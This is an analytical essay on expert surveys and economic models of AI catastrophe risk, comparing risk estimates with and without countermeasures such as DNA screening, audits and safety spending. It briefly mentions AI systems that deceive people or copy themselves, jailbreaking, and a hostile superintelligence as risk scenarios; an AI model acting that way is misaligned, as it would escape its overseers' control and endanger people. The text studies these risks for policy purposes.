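These forecasts are conditional only on what AI can do. Neither row gives a default risk, because the experts were free to assume whatever human response they thought likely in each scenario. They may well have assumed a worse response in the second scenario. In their written rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. The fivefold difference by 2050 and 2100 may therefore reflect both more dangerous technology and a weaker response to it.

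Some forecasters also wrote in their rationales that they expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, so their estimates depend partly on how people react. The median expert thought a smaller disaster was likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. To measure how much these forecasters' estimates depend on new rules, the institute would need to ask them for the risk of the larger catastrophe if a smaller one happens and no new rules follow.

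The panel did forecast one response separately, a restriction by the US, the UK or the EU on the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Forecasters who expected it early pointed to the European Commission's new powers under the EU AI Act and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that models had become dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected it late thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

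This 50% is the probability of one narrowly defined act. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This drastic step didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. The chance that governments do something substantial about dangerous AI must be higher than the chance that they do this one thing.

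The highlights don't give the risk of catastrophe if a government restricts a release, or if none does. Without those figures, the two forecasts can't show whether experts think a restriction would help. An expert who agrees with both medians would put the risk by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid, and the chance of a restriction at 50%. If rapid progress doesn't change the second figure, the risks with and without a restriction must average 5%. Both could be 5%, in which case the restriction achieves nothing, or the risk could be zero with a restriction and 10% without, in which case it prevents every catastrophe that would otherwise happen. One more question to the panel would have shown which is closer to the expert's view, which would matter to a campaigner for release restrictions.

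## Studies that ask for the risk with and without countermeasures

A few studies have asked experts to estimate a risk both with and without countermeasures. These pairs of estimates come closest to showing how much risk experts think people could remove, although most concern disasters far smaller than extinction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has no such pair because it didn't ask its members how dangerous AI would be if governments restricted it.

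### Epidemics and AI safeguards

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants gave one unconditional estimate, and others assuming that AI had gained certain abilities or that certain safeguards were in place.

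| What the experts supposed | Median expert's probability of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables this, but with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The influenza ability adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about 89% of the addition. This percentage is the better figure for judging whether safeguards could cancel out the danger that AI adds. The same reduction is 68% of the total 1.25% risk, which is the better figure for judging how much safer the world would be with the safeguards.

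Even the 89% may slightly overstate how much the safeguards reduce AI risk. Screening would also stop an order from someone who has never used a chatbot, so part of the 0.85-point fall could come from preventing epidemics that have nothing to do with AI.

The package of safeguards is quite demanding. Major economies would legally require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and look for suspicious orders. AI companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Leading models would also need closed weights, meaning that companies keep the numbers that make up a trained model private. The institute's headline finding mentions the screening and jailbreaking measures but not closed weights. Readers could therefore think that a company that publishes its weights would get the same benefit by making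 its model harder to jailbreak, but anyone who can download a model can try to strip out its protections.

None of the figures in the table is strictly a default risk. The 0.3% is an expected outcome, because it accounts for the chance that AI gains these abilities and for the safeguards the experts expected. The 1.25% is conditional on AI having the ability, but experts who already expected DNA screening may have factored some of it into their estimates. If so, the gap between no safeguards and full safeguards would be wider than 0.85 percentage points.

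The expected benefit is also much smaller if AI may never gain the ability. An expert who held all of the median views couldn't consistently think the influenza ability more than 24% likely by 2028, because a 24% chance of a 1.25% risk already accounts for the expert's entire 0.3% forecast. Through this scenario, the safeguards could therefore lower that forecast by at most about 0.2 points (24% of 0.85). The figure to use when comparing biosecurity with other causes is 0.2 or less, because 0.85 applies only once AI has the ability.

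Most of the experts expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But the institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Those who stood by their conditional estimates should therefore have raised their overall forecasts, though others might have decided that the test was a poor guide to the danger.

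### Disagreement behind the medians

Comparing medians can make a group look more hopeful about safeguards than its members are. Here are three invented experts whose answers have the same medians as those of the real experts.

| Expert | No conditions | With the influenza ability | With the ability and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| G | 0.2% | 1.25% | 0.2% |
| H | 1% | 3% | 3% |
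| Median | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% |

Two of the three think the safeguards would achieve nothing, yet the medians imply that safeguards would remove 89% of the added risk. The real experts probably weren't this divided, but the three medians alone can't rule it out. A better summary would calculate the reduction each expert expects from the safeguards, then take the median.

Forecasters disagree widely about how likely such an epidemic is. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the same institute. They asked about a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter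 gave 1% or more. Safeguards that removed two thirds of the risk would lower it by about 0.67 percentage points for someone who gave 1%, and by about 0.003 points for someone who gave 0.005%. Those two people could agree about how well DNA screening works and still disagree about whether it is worth paying for.

Parry and colleagues ran their survey alongside an experiment that tested one reason for concern, that LLMs could help novices reconstruct a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in such work. A randomly chosen group could use the internet and LLMs, including some LLMs with their biosecurity safeguards removed, while the rest could use only the internet. About 5.2% of the LLM group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference small enough to be due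 to chance. The median forecaster had predicted 27% for the LLM group and 12% for the internet-only group.

Learning this changed the forecasts of epidemics only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved much closer together, though the respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results. Imagining a later trial in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded but still only 5% of the internet group did raised their median to 0.7%.

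The trial tested the danger, and forecasters have no comparable evidence about the safeguards. Once models help novices in the laboratory, a trial could add a third group that uses the same models with the safeguards switched on. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, forecasters could base their estimates of the risk with safeguards on a measured effect.

### Twenty-four risks in two scenarios

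The 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study considered a much wider range of harms. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered and why, and can then revise their answers. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for business as usual, in which nobody adds further measures aimed at AI, and once for a scenario called "pragmatic mitigations". Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

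Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), along with power centralisation and a category covering inequality and unemployment (11% each). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The table shows the change between the scenarios for five risks, three of which stayed above 10%:

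| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall, in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries release unsafe systems because they are racing one another.

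The drop from 18 risks above 10% to five is a poor measure of what mitigations achieve. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points but stayed above 10%, while a risk that fell from 10.1% to 9.9% would have left the list. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some risks across it.

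Mitigations don't always reduce the largest risks most. Of the five risks in the table, competitive dynamics had the lowest chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but mitigations reduced that chance by the largest proportion. Power centralisation had the third highest chance, and it fell least. Environmental harm wasn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but its 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations tied for the highest. A government that ranked risks by severity alone would put power centralisation well above environmental harm, even though experts expected pragmatic efforts to leave the two about equally likely to be catastrophic.

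These comparisons are rough. The 95% intervals under business as usual overlap, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, so even the order of the risks is uncertain. MIT FutureTech's interactive *AI Priority Risk View* ranks all 24 risks by how much mitigations lower their average severity. The reductions range only from 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, so neighbouring risks in that ranking are probably indistinguishable.

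### What the experts took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean

Saeri and colleagues defined the scenario as one in which organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". They kept the definition to one sentence because they thought a more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. In a pilot test, six experts took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures. Saeri and colleagues accept that participants may still have imagined different policies.

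The experts' written comments suggest that they had different countermeasures in mind. One expert on discrimination was thinking of audits for bias, more varied training data, human oversight and basic compliance with the law. An expert on toxic content listed better filters and moderation, labels on synthetic media, pressure from advertisers and action against harassment. These answers are sensible for different risks, but they make it hard to say which policies would produce the reductions in the table.

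Participants also differed in how well they expected people to carry out the measures. The expert on discrimination still gave severe harm a 20% chance because the measures might be "unevenly applied, insufficiently enforced, or circumvented by competitive pressures". Someone who assumed the same audits and laws would work as intended would have given a lower figure. The averages therefore combine estimates that assume the measures work well with estimates that assume they are poorly carried out.

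The word "cost-effective" creates a further problem. A measure that achieves nothing can't be cost-effective, so anyone who accepted the scenario had already accepted that the efforts would do some good. It is therefore unsurprising that average severity fell for all 24 risks, and the size of the fall is more informative than the fact that it happened.

For a few risks, the scenario assumes that the problem is already partly solved. One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning that regulation doesn't keep up with AI, and a world in which governments make sensible efforts has less of that by definition. Competitive dynamics may have a similar problem. Racing is dangerous mainly because it discourages companies from taking precautions, but in the scenario they take some anyway. This could explain why the risk from competitive dynamics fell by the largest proportion in the table, so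 the drop doesn't show that races are easy to stop.

### Reduction and tractability

Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the most dangerous risks fell furthest. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or they may have fallen further because they started higher. If mitigations halved every risk, one at 20% would fall by ten points and one at 10% by five. Comparing the share of each risk removed corrects for these different starting points, and the shares in the table still range from 39% to 58%. Higher starting points therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the study can't separate the other two.

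They also state that they didn't measure how tractable each risk is. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, nonetheless introduces a set of expert comments as views on the "tractability" of the most severe harms, although the comments explain why some risks would persist. One expert wrote that the concentration of power is hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone". That leaves open whether competition law could reverse it, and Saeri and colleagues suggest competition law as the remedy.

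The two scenarios also leave out the response probability, the chance that the countermeasures are adopted. An expert who accepted the misalignment figures would have an expected outcome of 15.4% if that chance were 20%, and 10.6% if it were 80%. Several participants doubted that companies would hold back while racing each other, but nobody asked them for a probability.

Nor, as with Bensinger's survey, do the answers show how much of the eight-point reduction a partial effort would achieve, or at what cost.

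In a separate set of questions, Saeri and colleagues asked who is responsible for each risk, and participants gave the highest ratings to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A funder can't tell from these ratings who is able to reduce each risk, because they defined responsibility as a mixture of an obligation to act, the ability to act, and how far the actor contributes to the harm. A high rating for a company might mean that it could fix the problem, or only that it caused the problem and ought to do something.

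### How bad "catastrophic" is

These probabilities are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, largely because the study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm that is hard to quantify, such as a total surveillance state. MIT FutureTech notes that experts were supposed to use the highest level of harm that applied, so a risk could be catastrophic on financial grounds alone.

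A million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000 worldwide, whereas the tournaments described earlier asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The experts who gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe may have disagreed little or not at all with those forecasts.

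Countermeasures that work against one kind of catastrophe may not work against another. Backups and insurance could keep the losses from a cyberattack below $100 billion without doing anything to stop an AI system that was trying to kill everyone. A ban on building superintelligence might prevent extinction without reducing ordinary cybercrime. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore gives no indication of whether pragmatic mitigations would reduce the risk of extinction, or by how much.

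MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the 24 probabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But a single AI-designed pandemic could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the true figure could be far lower. The reductions overlap too, and adding them would credit one policy several times for preventing the same disaster.

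### Agreement that a measure works

Neither study can show which measure in a package reduces the risk. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked about measures one at a time. Their 76 experts said how far they agreed that each of 27 measures developers of large models could take would effectively reduce four types of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The survey predates the EU's guidance for such developers, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but many later policy debates are about the same measures.

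| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that would halt development or release | 51–78% |

These percentages show how many experts think a measure would help, but not how much risk it would remove. For example, all the experts might think incident reporting would help a little, while half think a firm limit on dangerous models would prevent most of the harm and half think it would do nothing. Reporting would get 100% agreement and the limit 50%, even though the experts' average estimate of the risk removed would be higher for the limit.

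The way the measures were chosen also made broad approval likely. Uuk and colleagues selected measures that could plausibly reduce risk, that experts had recommended for similar dangers, or that had worked in related fields. They then refined the list with help from a workshop of AI safety researchers. This process had probably removed the least promising ideas before the 76 experts saw the list.

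The survey distinguishes two of the meanings of "tractable", technical feasibility and political feasibility. Experts could say that a measure wasn't technically feasible, but at least 91% thought that each one was. The survey deliberately left out political feasibility by assuming that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would supervise them. Because everyone was imagining good implementation, the answers are easier to interpret than the Delphi study's, but they are a poor forecast of what a real law would achieve. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, where people might have had more to say about how such rules work in practice.

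Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert for a preferred combination of up to ten measures. Incident reporting, audits and risk assessments each appeared in more than 40% of these combinations. Combinations matter because measures can depend on each other, as when an audit finds a dangerous flaw but nobody has the power to stop the release. Without an estimate of the risk under each combination, though, nobody can tell whether adding a tenth measure to the other nine would reduce the risk further.

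### From a policy to a catastrophe

Forecasters can also break the question into steps and estimate how a policy would affect something that affects the risk. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, tried this in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 forecasters and specialists met for two days to look for the US policies and agreements between AI companies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI.

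They started with four scenarios for the world in 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI had improved and in whether companies and countries were cooperating or competing. The specialists then named developments that would make each scenario more likely. The organisers took the twenty or so most important developments, looked for policies that might affect them, and wrote forecasting questions about the links.

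One question about policies on computer hardware concerned the number of groups at the forefront of AI, meaning those that had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first truly transformative system. The median probability that there would be more than ten such groups in 2030 was 51% in one case and 68% in the other.

To turn that gap into a reduction in risk, someone would also have to estimate how much more dangerous a crowded field is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with more than ten groups and 6% with fewer. A policy that made the crowded field 17 percentage points less likely would then lower the risk by about 0.7 points. If the number of groups does not affect safety, the policy would not lower the risk in this way. It might still help in other ways, and Metaculus acknowledges that hardware policies would have other important effects.

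Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus advised readers not to treat the forecasts as authoritative. The method is more interesting than the numbers because at least one step in the argument can be checked, by counting the leading AI developers in 2030. The overall effect of pragmatic mitigations can't be checked directly, since nobody can observe the same five years both with and without them.

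One group at the workshop wrote a story about how a response might come about. Terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, the scandal turns opinion against unrestricted development, and the US leads other countries to a treaty limiting the size of training runs. China resists at first, then complies in return for access to chips. The treaty in this story comes about only because AI has already done serious harm. Someone who finds the story convincing should therefore expect a treaty mostly in futures with such harm, and should allow for that harm when estimating how safe the world would be with a treaty.

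## How the value of preventive work depends on both judgments

A funder who knows how far a policy would lower the risk of catastrophe still has to decide whether the reduction is worth the money. One common way to compare problems is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, created it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it exact definitions. (80,000 Hours advises people on choosing careers that do good.) The framework has three factors:

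importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplied together, they give the good done per extra dollar, because everything else cancels.

With AI catastrophe, solving the whole problem means removing all the remaining risk, so importance is the expected outcome multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. Tractability is the share of that risk that doubling the effort would remove. Suppose the risk is 10%, a thousand people work on it, and doubling their number would remove a hundredth of the risk. The second thousand people would then lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or about one in a million each. Halving either the initial risk or the share removed would halve this reduction, so the formula gives the two judgments equal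 weight.

80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the *remaining* problem doubling the effort would solve, so the formula should use the expected outcome rather than default risk. Using default risk would credit new workers with removing danger that others will remove anyway. 80,000 Hours also counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness. If AI companies do most of the useful work while pursuing profit, doubling the number of dedicated safety researchers will solve less, and the tractability score should be lower.

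*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies much less than importance. The argument assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. If that share is typically 10%, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, before people could expect to solve 10% of it. Few solvable problems are that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved after one doubling.

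Even if this is right, a hundredfold range in tractability could cancel most of the gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters' risk estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. The post also lists exceptions, including problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, and one commenter notes that Rob Bensinger has described MIRI's view of AI risk in similar terms. Another commenter gives the example of a COVID vaccine, for which doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

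### Two models of effort

Should a person who raises their p(doom) also change their estimate of tractability? That depends on how effort works.

In the first model, effort removes a fixed share of the risk, however large the risk is. If a safeguard would prevent catastrophe in one in a hundred of the futures that would otherwise end in it, the safeguard removes 1% of the risk, so the gain is proportional to p.

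In the second model, effort lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount d. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 90% risk has odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are negative below 50% and positive above it, with no limit in either direction. Lowering them by 0.01 cuts the odds by about 1%. When d is small, effort reduces the probability of catastrophe, p, by about p(1 − p)d, because p(1 − p) is the slope of the curve that converts log-odds into probability.

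The table gives the gain in percentage points under each model, along with a third that uses hazard.

| Risk before the effort | Log-odds | Effort removes 1% of the risk | Effort lowers log-odds by 0.01 | Effort removes 1% of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.9 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.046 |

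At a p(doom) of 5%, the two models give about the same gain from preventive work, so someone with a low p(doom) hardly needs to choose between them. But at 99%, the gain is about a hundred times larger under the fixed-share model than under the log-odds model.

The better model for a pessimist depends on why they are pessimistic. Suppose survival requires ten separate things to go right, each with a 63% chance. The risk is then 99%, and raising one of the ten chances to 64% lowers the risk by only about 0.016 percentage points. If survival instead depends on one safeguard with a 1% chance of working, the risk is also 99%, but raising that chance to 2% lowers it by a full percentage point. People with very high estimates usually give several reasons, which makes something like the log-odds model more plausible for them.

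The last column comes from the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), in which an AI lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet, and safety knowledge lowers it proportionally. The main policy moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on. It cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. The policy removes about half of the total hazard in both cases, but this lowers the probability by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. If someone extends the model to higher risks, the gain from a small proportional cut in hazard peaks at a starting risk of about 63% and then falls.

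Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so these figures show how the model behaves and are not a forecast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same model and keeps the 75%, but treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

### Working against long odds

Yudkowsky used log-odds in 2022 to argue that people should keep working on AI safety even though he thought humanity was almost certain to fail. He proposed that they measure their work by how much it raises the log-odds of survival. On that scale, doubling the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% is as big a step as going from 50% to 67%, even though it adds only 0.001 percentage points.

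When someone chooses between projects with known effects, probability and log-odds rank the projects in the same order, since log-odds rise whenever probability does. But log-odds are a bad way to compare work on different problems. Going from 50% to 60% is a smaller step in log-odds than going from 0.001% to 0.002%, yet it adds ten thousand times as much chance of survival. Yudkowsky took this into account, writing that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed closer to 50%, where the curve is steep, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

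He also hoped that people would be ready to take advantage if his pessimism turned out to be wrong. The chance that a pessimist is wrong can account for most of the value of their work. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the risk is 99.9% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. In the log-odds model with d = 0.01, their effort lowers the overall risk by about 0.026 percentage points, and more than 96% of that reduction comes from the hopeful case. They should probably choose work that would be useful if the hopeful case is true, as long as they don't start believing that it is.

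*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the goal of maximising log-odds for the sake of argument, but disputes the attitude Yudkowsky recommended, which he called dying with dignity. The post argues that this attitude is demotivating and recommends "playing to your outs" instead, a phrase from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win. This disagreement is about psychology, and someone could take either side without changing their p(doom).

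### Thorstad on continuing risk

So far a percentage point has been worth the same whatever the risk. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk can make survival itself less valuable, because people who survive one danger may soon die from another. His simplest model has four premises:

1. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v.
2. Every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r.
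3. The catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.
4. Action now lowers the risk in this century only.

The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r. This is only four centuries' worth of value if the risk r is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand centuries' worth if r is 0.1%.

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century and the expected future after it. The expected gain is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century.

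Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of a tenth of a point is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%. Under Thorstad's premises, the value of effort in the log-odds model is (1 − r) × d × v, which falls steadily as r rises. Someone who puts the risk at 99% every century should value the same effort a fiftieth as much as someone who puts it at 50%.

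Thorstad then relaxes the premises. If the value of each century grows linearly, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk per century is 20% and 5v when it is 2%, so the reduction is worth less to a pessimist. Without growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is still worth only five-ninths of a century's value at 20%. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to a related paper, argues that advanced technology might create an enormous amount of welfare quickly, so even a civilisation doomed in the long run could have a very valuable future.

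The most important reply is to the second premise. Many people who worry about existential risk think that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will be followed by very low risk if people survive it. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the perils last 20 centuries, it is worth only 0.4 centuries. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving if the danger ends after the weekend, but if it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

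Nearly all the value in the short case comes from one term in Thorstad's formula:

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × value of the safe future

N is the number of dangerous centuries. With N = 1, the value of removing a fixed share of the risk rises with r, so pessimism makes the work more valuable again. With N = 2, the value peaks at r = 50%, and with N = 10, it peaks at r = 10%. Whether Thorstad's conclusion applies to someone with a high p(doom) therefore depends on how long they expect the danger to last.

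Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a short time of perils: people might become wiser, richer societies might spend more on safety, or humanity might settle other planets. He finds none convincing enough. Settling Mars would help against asteroids, for example, but probably wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence. In a footnote he sets aside the argument that AI could end the perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission for anyone applying the paper to AI, because many people with high estimates expect superintelligence either to kill everyone or to make later dangers much easier to handle. Gan's baseline likewise assumes that the danger ends once developers have finished building the most capable AI and still control it.

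In an online discussion, Thorstad agreed that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. He says in *High risk, low reward* that his argument does little to challenge work whose benefits to people alive today already justify its cost.

### Jones's model of spending

Benefits to people alive today are all that the economist Charles Jones counts in his main results. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction from AI, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. The risk after spending x per person is

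δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx)

where N is the number of people. The rest of the formula keeps apart three judgments that p(doom) combines:

- δ0 is the risk if society spends nothing, which is a default risk. Jones's baseline is 1%.
- φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove. The baseline is a half, so the preventable risk is half a percentage point.
- α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets it through ξ, the share of the removable risk that people would eliminate by spending a whole year's GDP. The baseline for ξ is also a half.

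Jones values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. At that value, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is why so much spending is optimal in his model.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
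| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |

Lower effectiveness cuts the best level of spending by more than half. Higher effectiveness also reduces it, from 15.8% to 12.5%, because society needs less money to remove most of the danger. The best level of spending is therefore a poor measure of tractability, since it can be low either because spending doesn't work or because a little is enough.

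If effectiveness falls far enough, the best level of spending drops to zero. Jones shows that this happens when, approximately,

ξ × T × WTP < 1

T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if either the spending is five times less effective or the removable share is five times smaller.

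The size of the risk affects the result only through its product with the other two judgments. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% but thinks only a twentieth of it can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a tenth of that part. With Jones's other baseline figures, the left side is again about 0.6, so this person should want to spend nothing. The person in the second row of the table puts the risk at only 0.5% but should want to spend 8.3% of GDP every year.

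Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%. When Jones let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to about 13%.

These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. He drew the removable share evenly from zero to one, and the effectiveness of spending from zero to 0.99, because nobody has good measurements of either. He also assumed that effort removes the same share of the removable risk however large that risk is. This assumption makes little difference at a risk of 1% or 2%, but it could greatly overstate the benefit for someone who puts the risk at 90%. Jones makes a good case that spending a lot could be worthwhile even when the risk is quite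 low, but the case for any particular budget depends on figures for effectiveness that are mostly guesses.

### Does a precise p(doom) matter?

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that once AI has more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, it is the largest existential risk, and the exact probability between 1% and 99% hardly matters. The post asks whether any project is worth funding if the risk is 1–10% but not if it is 90–99%, or vice versa.

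This seems roughly right for some choices within AI safety. In Gan's model, safety research should start taking computing power from capability research at the same level of customer use whether the initial danger is 25% or 75%. If two projects each remove a fixed share of the risk, their ranking is the same at any p(doom).

The argument is weaker for choosing between problems. A commenter notes that donors have to multiply the size of the risk by how much they can change it, and the post's defender agrees that this would be more useful to know. The size of the risk also matters for budgets. Across risks from 1% to 99%, the benefit of the same effort varies 99-fold in the fixed-share model and about 25-fold in the log-odds model, where it is equally small at 1% and 99%.

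The same defender says that reducing the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, would make the expected value of the future ten times higher. This is true only of the second reduction, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, which is an increase of a tenth. The two reductions are equal in percentage points and in log-odds.

Another commenter, who works on setting priorities, objects that p(doom) can determine whether an action is good or bad. Suppose that racing to build AI before a rival lowers the danger from the rival by three percentage points but raises the risk of an accidental catastrophe by a tenth of its current level. If that risk is 10%, racing adds one point and is worthwhile. If it is 60%, racing adds six points and makes things worse. Both risks are above 1%, so a 1% threshold can't settle whether to race.

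### The chance that one person averts the disaster

A "Pascal's mugging" is a thought experiment in which a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the benefit is so large that, by a simple calculation, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Some people think working on AI safety is like handing over the wallet, and others reply that it can't be, because p(doom) is high.

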